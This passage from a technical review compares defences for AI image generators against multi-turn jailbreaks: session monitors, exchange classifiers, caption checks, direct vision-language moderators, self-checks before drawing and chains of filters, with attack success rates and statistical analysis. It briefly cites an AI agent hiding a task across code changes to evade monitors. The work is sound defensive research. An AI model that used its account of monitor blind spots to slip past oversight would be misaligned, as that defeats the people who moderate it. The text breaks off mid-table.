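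Even so, the monitor shows that a sequence of ordinary-looking prompts can contain enough information for a capable judge to detect an attack. This weakens the claim that a request can't be recognized once the user has split it, and makes a stronger judge the most promising change to the memory scanner.

### Whole-conversation classifiers in text chat

Researchers on text systems have compared monitors that read different amounts of the same conversation, but the image studies have not. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used 582 simulated sessions in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests to an AI agent, a system that can use tools such as email. They added 583 harmless sessions and set each monitor to flag at most 10% of them.

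A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful sessions. A second monitor also judged only the current message, but had the full conversation as context, and caught 94.3%. A third judged the combined purpose of all the tasks and caught 95.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the added context.

The monitors were much worse at timing their flags. Pramod and colleagues counted how often the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. The two monitors with the full conversation did so in 43.3% and 16.6% of harmful sessions, and the best monitor overall did so in 49.5%. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

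Timing is easier for an image generator, since a check before every picture always comes before the harm. A flag can still come too early and end the session of someone with a harmless plan halfway through. The 10% limit would also be far too lenient for a consumer service. The harmful sessions were fixed in advance, as in the picture-story test, and Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark do not show resistance to a deliberate attacker.

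Reading more history may not be enough against such an attacker. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that simply received more history missed it. Only a monitor that kept a running measure of suspicion caught it.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a guardrail of this kind for text chat. It keeps a short record of risk for each session, including how far the subject has drifted, what information has accumulated and whether the model's refusals have softened. An image generator could keep a similar record outside the session memory, so that deleting a blocked message would not erase it.

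Remembering refusals can cause false alarms. Pramod and colleagues built sessions in which the agent declined at the first harmful step, so nothing bad happened. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these sessions. A memory scanner could likewise flag a user who asks for something forbidden, accepts the refusal and then asks for a picture of a lighthouse.

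### Anthropic's exchange classifiers

Anthropic used to guard its Claude chat models with one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. Attackers learned to get replies that look harmless when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The classifier checks the reply in small batches as the model writes, and can stop the reply partway.

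The team paid people to look for ways around each system, using questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older pair and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half the rate per query.

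With only two vulnerabilities found in the exchange classifier, however, the difference could be due to chance. If both systems were equally vulnerable, we would expect the exchange classifier to have about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities, given its share of the queries, and it would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. The search times also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break. The only method found against it that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four found against the older pair.

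The classifier needed no special training for its new task. The team took their standard input classifier and gave it the reply as well. But it cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, so they added a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If it costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e goes through to the second stage, then

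average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's system, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10%, which gives 0.43c₂. This arrangement, newer models and more efficient software together cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. A later version replaced the first stage with a simple detector that reads the chat model's internal signals. That version used over 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

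#### What carries over to images

The central idea carries over well. An image generator could send the combined session text and the finished picture to one judge:

I = F_ex(m, M(m))

Here m is the combined text, M(m) is the generated picture, and F_ex is the judge, a vision-language model that receives both. The text can help the judge recognise something ambiguous in the picture, and the judge can also detect content in the picture that the text doesn't mention. In an editing session, it would also need the uploaded image.

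Stopping a reply partway is harder with images than with text, because a half-made picture may show little that a judge can recognise, while a sentence can reveal its meaning after a few words. The service would usually have to generate the whole picture before checking it, which is one reason to keep a scanner in front of the image model as well.

Anthropic's figures do not apply to image generators. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a classifier for that subject rarely needs to flag anything. Requests to an image generator from artists, teachers and parents come much closer to what rules on nudity and violence prohibit, so the rate of false refusals would probably be higher.

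The two-stage design could make it practical to use a strong judge across all sessions, but a request that the lightweight first filter lets through never reaches that judge. If an image provider used a moderator like the one in VisionFlow to choose which sessions to examine more closely, it would miss those that avoid naming anything forbidden. The first stage would have to read the whole session and flag far more than would be acceptable to block outright.

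## Captioning the image before moderating it

In caption-based moderation, one model describes the finished picture and a text moderator judges the description. Because it works from the picture itself, this method can catch two things that a scan of the session text misses: content from an uploaded photograph and anything the image model adds by itself.

### From picture to verdict

On the fourth turn of the lighthouse session, the check would go like this:

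1. The image model draws the moonlit scene with the blue boat.
2. A vision-language model, acting as the captioner, receives the picture with an instruction to describe it, and writes a caption.
3. A text moderator classifies the caption as safe or unsafe.
4. If the caption passes, the service releases the picture. If not, the user gets a failure notice.

In the notation used earlier, two parts take the place of the output moderator, with Cap for the captioner and F_text for the text moderator:

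I = F_text(Cap(M(m)))

Zhao and colleagues argue that image generators are easier to attack than text chatbots because image moderators lag behind text moderators and because implied meaning is harder to detect in a picture. Their method captions the image, which is meant to put that meaning into words that the stronger text moderator can act on.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*. They found that vision-language models have robust safety mechanisms for text but remain vulnerable to harmful pictures. Turning pictures into text predates VisionFlow, and *Agentic Moderation* (2025) lists it among the known defences for such models. However, those defences protect a chat model that answers questions about a picture. The gap may be smaller for a moderator because its task is narrower.

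The result of a caption check depends on the captioning model and what the service asks it to describe. In describing their method, Zhao and colleagues don't name the model or give its instructions. Their figures therefore apply to one unspecified model, and a better one could change them considerably.

### What happened when captions replaced the image moderator

The test kept OpenAI's text moderator on the user's messages and swapped its image moderator for the caption check. The attack then succeeded more often and needed fewer messages:

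| Prompt set | Image moderator | Caption check | Rise | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBCDE | 32.3% | 41.7% | 9.4 points | 12.18 → 10.31 |
| UnsafeDiff | 28.7% | 36.0% | 7.3 points | 10.26 → 8.54 |

With the same assumptions as for the memory scanner, 300 independent trials for VBCDE and 150 for UnsafeDiff, the intervals are:

VBCDE: SE = √[(0.323 × 0.677)/300 + (0.417 × 0.583)/300] ≈ 0.039, so the rise is 9.4 ± 7.7 points, or 1.7 to 17.1.

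UnsafeDiff: SE = √[(0.287 × 0.713)/150 + (0.360 × 0.640)/150] ≈ 0.054, so the rise is 7.3 ± 10.6 points, or −3.3 to 17.9.

Only the VBCDE interval excludes zero. It still does after the earlier adjustments for repeated runs and shared prompts, which assume a correlation of 0.6 between runs and 0.5 between the two set-ups and give an interval of 1.3 to 17.5 points. If the set-ups were less correlated, the interval could include zero. Assuming independence, the average of the two rises, weighted by precision, is 8.7 ± 6.2 points. This evidence of harm is firmer than the scanner test's evidence of benefit.

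If the message averages include failed attacks, the number of messages the attacker sent per unsafe image also fell, from about 38 to 25 on VBCDE and from about 36 to 24 on UnsafeDiff. The images that got through were slightly closer to the forbidden target. Their similarity scores, where higher means closer, rose from 0.636 to 0.658 on VBCDE and from 0.701 to 0.718 on UnsafeDiff.

A caption check is still better than no output check. With only OpenAI's text moderator on the messages, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time, probably on UnsafeDiff. Adding the caption check lowered this by 11.3 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 22.4), about 60% of the 18.6-point reduction from adding the image moderator instead.

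#### Whether the text moderator was really the stronger one

OpenAI's text and image moderators in VisionFlow both run on OpenAI's Omni moderation model, which accepts either kind of input. The caption check probably used this model too. If so, switching between the image and its caption changed only the classifier's input, and the image was more useful to the classifier than the caption.

The general claim about text moderators could still be true. OpenAI's text moderator barely outperformed a list of banned words when it checked the attack's messages, so it was a poor test of what text moderation can do. The guardrail in *When the Editing Intent Is Split* did much better with descriptions than with text extracted from the images, but this doesn't show that a description works better than the image itself.

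### Why a caption can help without adding evidence

A caption made from the image alone cannot contain more evidence about safety than the image does. Information theory gives this an exact form. Let U be the answer to the question "does this picture break the rules?", I the picture and c its caption. The mutual information MI(U; I) measures, in bits, how much the picture reduces uncertainty about U. Then

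MI(U; c) ≤ MI(U; I)

This is the data processing inequality, and the proof is short. The information that the picture and caption hold together can be split in two ways:

MI(U; I, c) = MI(U; I) + MI(U; c | I)

MI(U; I, c) = MI(U; c) + MI(U; I | c)

The bar means "given". The caption adds no information about U once the image is known, so MI(U; c | I) is zero. The last term, MI(U; I | c), is the information the image adds once the caption is known, and it can't be negative. Setting the two lines equal gives the inequality.

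A captioner has broad general knowledge, so it may recognise a flag or a historical uniform that a small classifier would miss. This does not violate the inequality, because the knowledge was fixed before the picture arrived and helps the captioner describe evidence already in the picture. If the captioner also received the session text, the caption could contain evidence from outside the picture, and the upper limit would become MI(U; I, m), where m is the combined text.

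#### The colour of the boat

Suppose the provider bans pictures of blue boats by moonlight, and the captioner writes, "A lighthouse on a rocky coast at night, with a small rowing boat in the water." The caption is accurate but leaves out the boat's colour, which the ban depends on. The text moderator can either let the picture through or block every picture of a boat at night, including those of red boats.

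For example, half the boats in a collection of moonlit pictures might be blue and half red. Anyone who looks at a picture can tell whether it breaks the rule, so each picture holds one bit of information about U. If the captioner mentions the colour 60% of the time, whichever colour it is, the captions hold 0.6 bits on average. A perfect text moderator would then be right 80% of the time, because it would judge those 60% correctly and guess right on half of the rest.

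An image moderator that is right 90% of the time would do better than moderating from captions, but one that is right only 75% of the time would do worse, even though it has access to the whole image.

The same comparison works for any rule. Let e(I) be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve from the pictures, and e(c) the lowest from the captions. Real classifiers fall short of the best possible, by s_image and s_text respectively. The two checks then have these error rates:

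image moderator: e(I) + s_image

caption check: e(c) + s_text

Captioning reduces errors only if

s_image > s_text + [e(c) − e(I)]

The term in brackets is the loss from captioning, which is 20 points in the boat example. The weak image moderator falls short by 25 points, so captioning works better if the text moderator is perfect. If the text moderator adds ten points of error, captioning loses 30 points in total and works worse than the image moderator.

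The VisionFlow result suggests that the right side was larger there, because swapping in the caption check let more unsafe pictures through. This inference assumes that the two checks were about equally strict. A more lenient check lets more through even if it distinguishes safe from unsafe just as well, and the published comparison doesn't include false refusal rates, which would reveal a difference in strictness.

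### Failures of the captioner and of the text moderator

An unsafe picture can pass a caption check because the captioner failed to describe the problem, or because the text moderator failed to recognise it. The VisionFlow figures combine the two. The table separates them, and its last column is inference from how each part works:

| Failure | What the text moderator receives | Content most likely affected |
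|---|---|---|
| The captioner leaves something out | An accurate but incomplete caption | Small objects, symbols, lettering, a real person's identity |
| The captioner softens the wording | A mild account of the right scene | Violence and sexual content |
| The captioner refuses to describe the picture | An apology, or nothing | The most explicit pictures |
| The text moderator misses the meaning | A caption that contains everything it needs | Harm that arises from a combination of ordinary things |

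A short caption will usually leave out some of a picture's details, and a general instruction doesn't tell the captioner which ones matter. Many different details can matter for moderation. In *Moderator*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked 153 problematic prompts against the rules of large social platforms and found 24 kinds of moderation need. Nearly all their cases concerned an object, an action or the style of the whole image.

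A caption should handle large objects best. Actions are harder, because the caption has to make clear who is doing what to whom. Two people "together on a beach" could be dancing or fighting. Style is probably the easiest to lose, since a caption can describe a picture's contents perfectly without mentioning that it looks like a press photograph. That detail could matter a great deal for fake news, which is on Wang and colleagues' list.

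The same list includes falsified history and misuse of a person's likeness, which may be impossible to identify even from a complete description of the visible scene. A picture of a politician opening a bridge is harmless unless the event never happened, in which case it may be disinformation. The text moderator can't assess whether the event happened if the caption doesn't name the politician.

Moderation rules also depend on context. Wang and colleagues cite Facebook's ban on certain nudity, which makes exceptions for breastfeeding, birth, health and protest. If a caption mentioned the nudity in a permitted picture but left out the hospital setting, the moderator would block the picture.

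Even when a captioner detects the relevant content, it may soften the wording. A model trained to be polite might describe an injured man as "a man resting on the ground". The caption then contains only weak evidence, and a text moderator that depends on explicit words will probably let it pass.

Many vision-language models have safety training and may refuse to describe an explicit picture. If the service passes that refusal on as a caption, the text moderator receives a harmless apology and approves the picture. The service should treat a refusal as a reason to block the picture or send it to another check. This would catch some of the worst images, but it would also flag harmless ones that the captioner refuses to describe.

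Someone with access to the captions could find out which part failed by showing human reviewers only the captions of the unsafe pictures that got through. If the reviewers would have blocked a picture based on its caption, the text moderator failed; otherwise, the captioner did. A provider would then know which model to replace, since a stronger text moderator can't recover a detail that the caption left out.

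The captioner's instruction may be the easiest thing to fix. A provider could give the captioner its moderation rules, or ask direct questions such as "What colour is the boat?" and "Is it night?" Captions would then omit fewer details relevant to the rules the provider thought of, but the captioner would come close to making the moderation decision itself.

### Vision-language moderators that judge the picture directly

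A direct moderator receives the picture and a written policy together and returns a verdict. This avoids losing details in a caption written without reference to the policy. In the boat example, the moderator would check the picture itself against the rule about blue boats.

*SafeVision* (2025) describes a moderator of this kind with two modes. The fast mode only classifies the image, while the other also explains the decision. Providers can change the policy without retraining the model. Its developers report a time of under 100 milliseconds per image, whereas a caption check needs one model to write a description and then a second to read it. The explaining mode also gives providers a written reason for each block, an advantage that might otherwise favor captioning.

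Zhao and colleagues tested two direct moderators, each as the only filter in VisionFlow. The attack succeeded 22.7% of the time against LlavaGuard and 41.3% against Llama Guard. Assuming 150 independent trials for each moderator, the 95% confidence interval for the 18.6-point difference is 8.3 to 28.9 points. Both moderators are vision-language models built for safety checks, so choosing this type does not by itself ensure a low attack success rate. OpenAI's image moderator fell between them at 30.7%.

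The caption check's 36.0% on UnsafeDiff also falls between the results for the two direct moderators, even though it ran with an input moderator and they did not. It let through 13.3 points more than LlavaGuard (interval 3.1 to 23.5), so a provider with a good direct moderator would have done worse by replacing it with this caption check. A provider with a moderator like Llama Guard might have done slightly better, but the 5.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

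These comparisons can't show whether captioning was the cause, because LlavaGuard was built for safety assessment and VisionFlow's captioner may have been a general-purpose model. A fairer test would use one vision-language model to apply the same policy to the image and, separately, to its own caption without the image. The difference between the two results would be the loss from captioning, written as e(c) − e(I) in the formula, plus any difference in how well the model reads images and text.

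#### A more structured description

*USD* (2025) takes an approach between captioning an image and judging it directly. It works from a scene graph, a structured list of the things in a picture and the relations between them. For the lighthouse picture, the graph might include "boat, in, water" and "moon, above, lighthouse". The paper argues that a detector struggles to extract an abstract idea such as harm from the overall features of an image.

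A scene graph would suit rules about actions because it has a place for who does what to whom, which a free caption can leave out. It could still miss the colour of the boat if it recorded only objects and relations. Any fixed format leaves something out, and it protects only against the omissions its designers foresaw.

#### Captions as one signal among several

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses generated captions differently in a video moderation system. In *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a network combines the caption with the title, text recognised in the video and other risk signals before reaching a decision. If the caption leaves out a detail such as the boat's colour, the title or another signal may supply it.

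An image generator could do something similar by captioning each photograph a user uploads and storing the caption with the conversation. The memory scanner would then have some description of the photograph when it checks "Paint the boat blue". A verdict of "safe" would not help, because the photograph was safe when it arrived. Nobody has reported a test of this arrangement, and anything the caption left out would also be missing from the memory. The idea still suggests that captions may be more useful for connecting turns than for replacing the final check of the picture.

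### Describing the picture before drawing it

A service can also have the generating model describe the image before drawing it. The model then checks whether the described image is acceptable and draws it only if it is, so no image is generated for a blocked request.

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) tests this idea as "think twice" prompting. According to the researchers, safeguards failed over several edits because they focused on the current turn and gave more weight to the request than to the picture it would produce. Describing the picture before generating it addresses both problems.

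They took 40 test cases that had got past all four models in their study, and ran them again with one of three instructions added. These are the shares of cases that the models then stopped:

| Added instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture first | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Judge first whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
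| Do both | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

Description alone gave the two OpenAI models almost no protection, since they could describe a forbidden picture and then draw it. Nearly all of the benefit came from asking the models to judge safety, and adding the description stopped only about five more of the 160 attempts (40 cases on each of four models). In a caption check, the text moderator makes that judgement, so if it is weak, a good description may help as little as it did here.

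Gemini's 55% and 48% are harder to interpret. The researchers chose only cases that had already succeeded, so some would probably have failed on a second try even without a new instruction. The OpenAI results suggest that such failures were rare on those models, but they may have been more common on Gemini.

The 97% looks much better than any result in VisionFlow, in large part because of how the test was set up. The cases were fixed in advance, so nobody changed them in response to a refusal. With only 40 cases per model, a model could also get a perfect score by chance. An attack that works 7% of the time would fail on all 40 cases in about one of every 18 experiments. The table also doesn't include results for harmless requests, and a model told to consider safety before every picture may refuse more of them.

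The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. A self-check could fail in a model like Gemini 3.1 Image, which often drew a picture when Leng and colleagues asked it for a verdict.

#### Descriptions that newer systems already write

The paper on "think twice" prompting describes the method as inefficient, since the model has to write a description of every picture. This is less of a problem now, because newer image systems often reason about a request or rewrite it before drawing, to get a better picture. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) trains a model to do so and reports large gains in image editing over Qwen-Image-Edit. Where a service already produces text like this, checking it for safety would require only a call to a text moderator.

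The text may not describe the whole picture, though. *Unified Thinker* (2026) turns a user's instruction into a detailed prompt for an image model. The prompt covers the full scene for a new picture, but only the change for an edit. A "golden rule" forbids repeating anything that stays the same, since repetition can make the image model alter things it should leave alone.

On the fourth turn of the lighthouse session, such a system would therefore produce a more precise version of "Paint the boat blue", which would contain no information about the moon for a moderator to check. A provider could request a second description, of the complete result, just for the safety check, but would have to pay for that one too.

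#### When the picture differs from the plan

A description written before the image is generated covers only the planned content. The image model may add something else or misinterpret an innocent phrase. Because the description is based on the session text, it can't contain evidence about anything that enters the picture later by chance.

In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps to look at the generated picture. Their baseline was a language model that rewrites risky prompts without seeing any picture. Their own system gives a vision-language model both the prompt and the generated picture, and the model either keeps the picture or revises the prompt for another attempt. They used 50 test prompts in each of six categories, and two automatic detectors checked the final pictures.

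With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detectors flagged 38% of the pictures from the text-only method. The share fell to 35% when the vision-language model could make one revision and to 31% when it could make three. On two later versions of Stable Diffusion, three revisions lowered the share from 37% to 30% and from 35% to 30%.

The gains are modest. Assuming one picture per prompt, the seven-point drop on version 1.4 has an interval of about ±7.6 points, so it could be chance, although all three versions improved. The extra revisions also require generating more pictures. Because the system aimed to produce a safer picture instead of refusing, these shares can't be compared with attack success rates.

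The test is still relevant to whether to describe the image before or after generating it. A description written beforehand can stop clear cases with little compute, provided that a capable judge reads it. But text that looks safe can lead to an unsafe picture, and only a check of the finished picture can catch that.

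## Adding more moderators to the chain

A check before drawing and a check of the finished picture catch different things, so a provider may want both, or several of each. Any moderator in the chain can block, so an unsafe picture reaches the user only if all of them miss it.

### The blocking rule

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark of filters for image generators, write this rule as a formula. For a prompt p and a picture M(p), a simplified version is:

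delivered = C_text(p) × C_image(M(p))

Each moderator returns 1 for "safe" or 0 for "unsafe", and the results are multiplied, so a single 0 blocks delivery. If the messages and pictures stay the same, adding a moderator can't let more through, and the chain misses no more unsafe content than its best moderator does alone. However, each added moderator also gives harmless requests another chance of being blocked.

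Zhao and colleagues nevertheless measured a higher attack success rate with two moderators than with either alone. In VisionFlow, the attack succeeded 40.0% of the time against the text embedding detector, 36.0% against the image classifier, and 43.7% against the two together. This doesn't contradict the rule, because both the pictures and the messages changed between tests.

An image model starts from random noise, so the same messages may produce a forbidden picture in one session and a milder one in the next. When Zhao and colleagues sent finished message sequences through the same filters again, the success rate fell from 29.3% to 16.0% for one pair of filters and rose from 32.3% to 36.3% for another. Chance could also explain the rise from 36.0% to 43.7%, a difference of 7.7 ± 11.0 points assuming 150 independent trials for each set-up.

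The messages vary because the attacker reacts to blocks. An extra filter might block a message that would have led to a picture too mild to count as unsafe. The attacker then has to try something else, which may work better.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a clear case of this with text chatbots. One of their safeguards sends several altered copies of a prompt to the chatbot and returns an answer from the majority. On the model Llama 2, attacks succeeded 50% of the time with this safeguard and 15% without it. But the prompts the attacker had developed against the safeguard also worked 42% of the time on the unprotected model, so most of the rise came from stronger prompts.

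A provider can measure what a filter adds by running the same saved messages and pictures through the chain with and without that filter. To learn how well the chain stops a real attacker, the provider also has to run new attacks on the complete chain.

### How much a second filter can add

The value of a second filter depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates, the shares of unsafe pictures that each filter lets through. Then

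P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here r is the correlation between the two filters' misses, not the round number. It is zero if a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance that the other misses.

The formula follows from scoring each filter 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both filters miss, so its average is P(both miss). The covariance of the scores is that average minus m₁m₂. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, √[m₁(1 − m₁)] and √[m₂(1 − m₂)], gives r, and solving for P(both miss) gives the formula.

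Suppose a provider bans pictures of blue boats by moonlight and tests two filters on 100 of them. Filter A misses 40 and filter B misses 30.

- If the misses are independent, r = 0 and P(both miss) = 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. The chain lets 12 pictures through.
- If they are strongly correlated, with r = 0.7, P(both miss) = 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.224 ≈ 0.277. The chain lets about 28 pictures through.

Filter B alone lets 30 pictures through. Adding filter A stops 18 of those if the two filters' misses are independent, but only about two if they are strongly correlated. The misses would probably be strongly correlated if both filters failed on small boats, and less so if A failed on small boats and B failed on dimly lit pictures. With these miss rates, r can't exceed 0.80, because the filters can't both miss more than the 30 pictures that B misses.

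### Seven pairs of filters in VisionFlow

Zhao and colleagues tested seven pairs, each with one text filter and one image filter. The table sets their attack success rates beside those for each filter alone:

| Text filter | Image filter | Text filter alone | Image filter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Image classifier | 48.7% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| Text embedding detector | Image classifier | 40.0% | 36.0% | 43.7% |
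| Keyword list | Q16 | 48.7% | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Text embedding detector | Q16 | 40.0% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Keyword list | Stable Diffusion safety checker | 48.7% | 42.3% | 34.0% |
| Text embedding detector | Stable Diffusion safety checker | 40.0% | 42.3% | 32.3% |
| OpenAI text moderator | OpenAI image moderator | 47.3% | 30.7% | 28.7% |

The pairs averaged 33.6%, which is 11.7 points below the average for text filters alone but only 1.0 point below the average for image filters alone. Adding a text filter to an image filter therefore seems to help very little.

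That comparison slightly understates the benefit of pairing, because the image-only average of 34.6% includes LlavaGuard and Llama Guard, which Zhao and colleagues didn't pair with anything. If each image filter counts as often as it appears in the table, the image-only average is 36.6%, and adding a text filter lowers it by 3.0 points. The benefit is still small, and the change varies from a fall of ten points for one pair to a rise of nearly eight for another. Each comparison has a margin of about ten points, so these differences don't show which filters work well together.

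### Why these results don't reveal the correlation

Putting the OpenAI figures straight into the formula makes the two moderators' failures look strongly correlated. If they failed independently, the attack should succeed against both 47.3% × 30.7% = 14.5% of the time, but the measured rate was 28.7%.

The mistake is to treat attack success rates as miss rates. An attack also fails if the image model draws something harmless, whatever the filters do. Let b be the share of attempts that would succeed without any filter. Then

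text moderator alone: b × m₁ = 0.473

image moderator alone: b × m₂ = 0.307

both: b × P(both miss) = 0.287

Zhao and colleagues don't report b, and the correlation depends heavily on it:

| Success with no filter (b) | Text moderator's miss rate | Image moderator's miss rate | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 93% | 61% | 0 |
| 60% | 79% | 51% | 0.37 |
| 75% | 63% | 41% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 47% | 31% | 0.62 |

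If about half of the attempts would succeed without filters, the moderators fail independently. If nearly all would succeed, r is close to 0.70, the highest value that these rates allow. The 28.7% figure also has a margin of error of about seven points, so the moderators could be failing independently even if b were as high as about 68%.

JailbreakDiffBench shows that attacks can pass the filters far more often than they succeed. In one of its tests of single-prompt attacks, 57% of attempts passed both a prompt checker and an image checker, but only 8.25% produced a harmful picture.

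Even a reported value of b would not be enough, because the formula requires both filters' verdicts on the same attempts, and the attacker adapted to each set-up separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how well results from separate attacks predict the success rate against a chain. They attacked six safeguards one at a time and counted the harmful requests that got past all of them, which predicted an attack success rate of 47% for the full chain. When they attacked the chain itself, the rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the strongest safeguard alone. The chain reduced the rate by less than half as much as the separate results had suggested.

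### Whether different moderators make different mistakes

#### The same material through several filters

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) ran several filters on the same 400 generated images, which two people had labelled. The Stable Diffusion safety checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, an older research classifier on 73.5% and a moderation API on 89.2%.

The safety checker made 164 mistakes and the API made 43, so the safety checker was wrong on at least 121 images that the API got right. This doesn't prove that adding the safety checker would improve a chain, because it could also have been wrong on all 43 images that the API got wrong, and many of its extra mistakes may be false alarms.

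*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring the overlap. It tested five image models on prompts aimed at cultural blind spots and on a control set, and reported how many prompts passed a text filter, an image filter and both. On the control set, the share that passed both was always within 2.3 percentage points of the share expected if the two filters were independent.

The gap is small partly because the filters blocked so few prompts. The control figures are consistent with a set of 140 prompts. With a set that size, each filter would have blocked 11 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Four of those would have been blocked by both filters, compared with about one if the filters were independent. The correlation between the filters would then be 0.31 on this model and between −0.08 and 0.31 on the other four. The overlaps are too small to estimate the correlation precisely, but they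 suggest that the filters mostly caught different prompts.

Even so, combining two filters with different strengths does little to stop content that neither one recognises. On that model, 87% of the control prompts passed both filters, as did an average of 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts.

#### Strengths that depend on the type of content

Moderators' different strengths are clearer when results are separated by type of content. Jin and colleagues tested text moderators on 3,750 unsafe prompts in nine categories. Google's moderator caught 93% of the prompts about illegal activity and 71% of the sexual ones, while an open classifier caught 65% and 87%, respectively. A chain catches at least as much as its better member in each category, so the two together would catch at least 81% of all the prompts, compared with 77% for the open classifier alone. Both were weak on copyright, where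 Google's moderator caught 30% of the prompts and the open classifier caught 45%.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) found similar specialisation among 19 text guardrails, and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that one image classifier was good at detecting pornography but weak on other risks. A provider could therefore choose a second filter to cover the category where the first is weakest.

Variety among filters matters less when one is much stronger than the other. In JailbreakDiffBench, GPT-4o caught 86.4% of 5,439 unsafe images, while OpenAI's image moderator caught 4.0%. Even if the moderator caught only images that GPT-4o missed, adding it would raise the detection rate by only four percentage points.

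#### Checks that use different evidence

Text and image filters also use different evidence. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) labelled captions and images separately in a large generated collection. In 39% of the pairs, one was safe and the other unsafe.

Most of this disagreement wouldn't help to stop unsafe images, however. Unsafe text with a safe image made up 30.5% of all pairs, while safe text with an unsafe image made up only 8.4%. The text was safe in about 14% of the pairs with an unsafe image, so even a perfect text filter would miss those images. Since a perfect image filter would catch every unsafe image, a text filter helps the chain only when the image filter makes mistakes. That benefit should be smaller in a multi-turn attack, where the individual messages look harmless by design.

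Cunningham and colleagues found that a detector reading Claude's internal signals agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the detector with a classifier also reduced successful attacks more than combining the two classifiers did. The team averaged the scores instead of letting either filter block alone, and chose the weights on the test data, so the result may overstate the combination's benefit. It still suggests that an image service might gain more from adding a detector inside its image model than from adding another outside classifier.

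#### When the request explains the correlation

A measured correlation between filters may come more from the requests than from the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared pairs among seven safeguards and found correlations of up to 0.65. But when they attacked the chatbot twice with no safeguard, the two sets of results still had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Once they accounted for this, the average correlation among pairs that didn't include the strongest safeguard fell by 71%.

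Their chains gained little from combining different mechanisms. None of the four pairs they attacked as complete chains did better than its stronger member. Several safeguards blocked almost nothing, so they could add little protection. The strongest, a guard model (a separate classifier for prompts and answers), held the success rate to 3%, but it let 19% through against a different attack that made far fewer attempts. A filter that looks redundant in one test may therefore matter against another attacker. Tests of image generators face the same measurement problems, although the figures don't carry over because these were single-message attacks on text models.

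### Captioning added to the image moderator

The caption check did worse than the image moderator as a replacement for it, but when Zhao and colleagues used both, the attack succeeded less often than in the default set-up:

| Prompt set | Default filters | With caption check added | Fall | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBCDE | 32.3% | 26.7% | 5.6 points | 12.18 → 12.63 |
| UnsafeDiff | 28.7% | 24.7% | 4.0 points | 10.26 → 10.87 |

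With the same assumptions as before, the intervals for the fall are −1.7 to 12.9 points (VBCDE) and −6.0 to 14.0 points (UnsafeDiff), both of which include zero. The average fall, weighted by precision, is 5.0 ± 5.9 points. As with the memory scanner, a modest benefit is likely but not certain.

The pipeline's middle filter was almost certainly OpenAI's image moderator, though the paper, apparently by mistake, lists an "OpenAI output text moderator" between the input text moderator and the caption check. The image moderator is the default output filter, and the same passage describes captioning as a supplement to the existing output filter. A text moderator couldn't check a picture without a caption, and running the same moderator twice on one caption would add almost nothing, so it would hardly explain a fall from 41.7% with captioning alone to 26.7% on VBCDE.

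With only the input moderator, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. Adding the image moderator lowered this to 28.7%, and adding the caption check instead lowered it to 36.0%. If the two output checks failed independently, the attack should succeed against both about 28.7% × 36.0% / 47.3% = 21.8% of the time. The measured rate was 24.7%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between their failures.

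This is only a rough estimate, because the attacker adapted to each set-up and the 2.9-point gap is well within the measurement error. But it is consistent with the caption check catching some pictures that the image moderator misses.

### Ranking the three defences

As before, the figures for messages per unsafe image assume that the published averages include failed attacks.

| Set-up | Success, VBCDE | Success, UnsafeDiff | Messages per unsafe image, VBCDE | Messages per unsafe image, UnsafeDiff |
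|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default filters | 32.3% | 28.7% | 38 | 36 |
| Memory scanner added | 27.7% | 21.3% | 51 | 55 |
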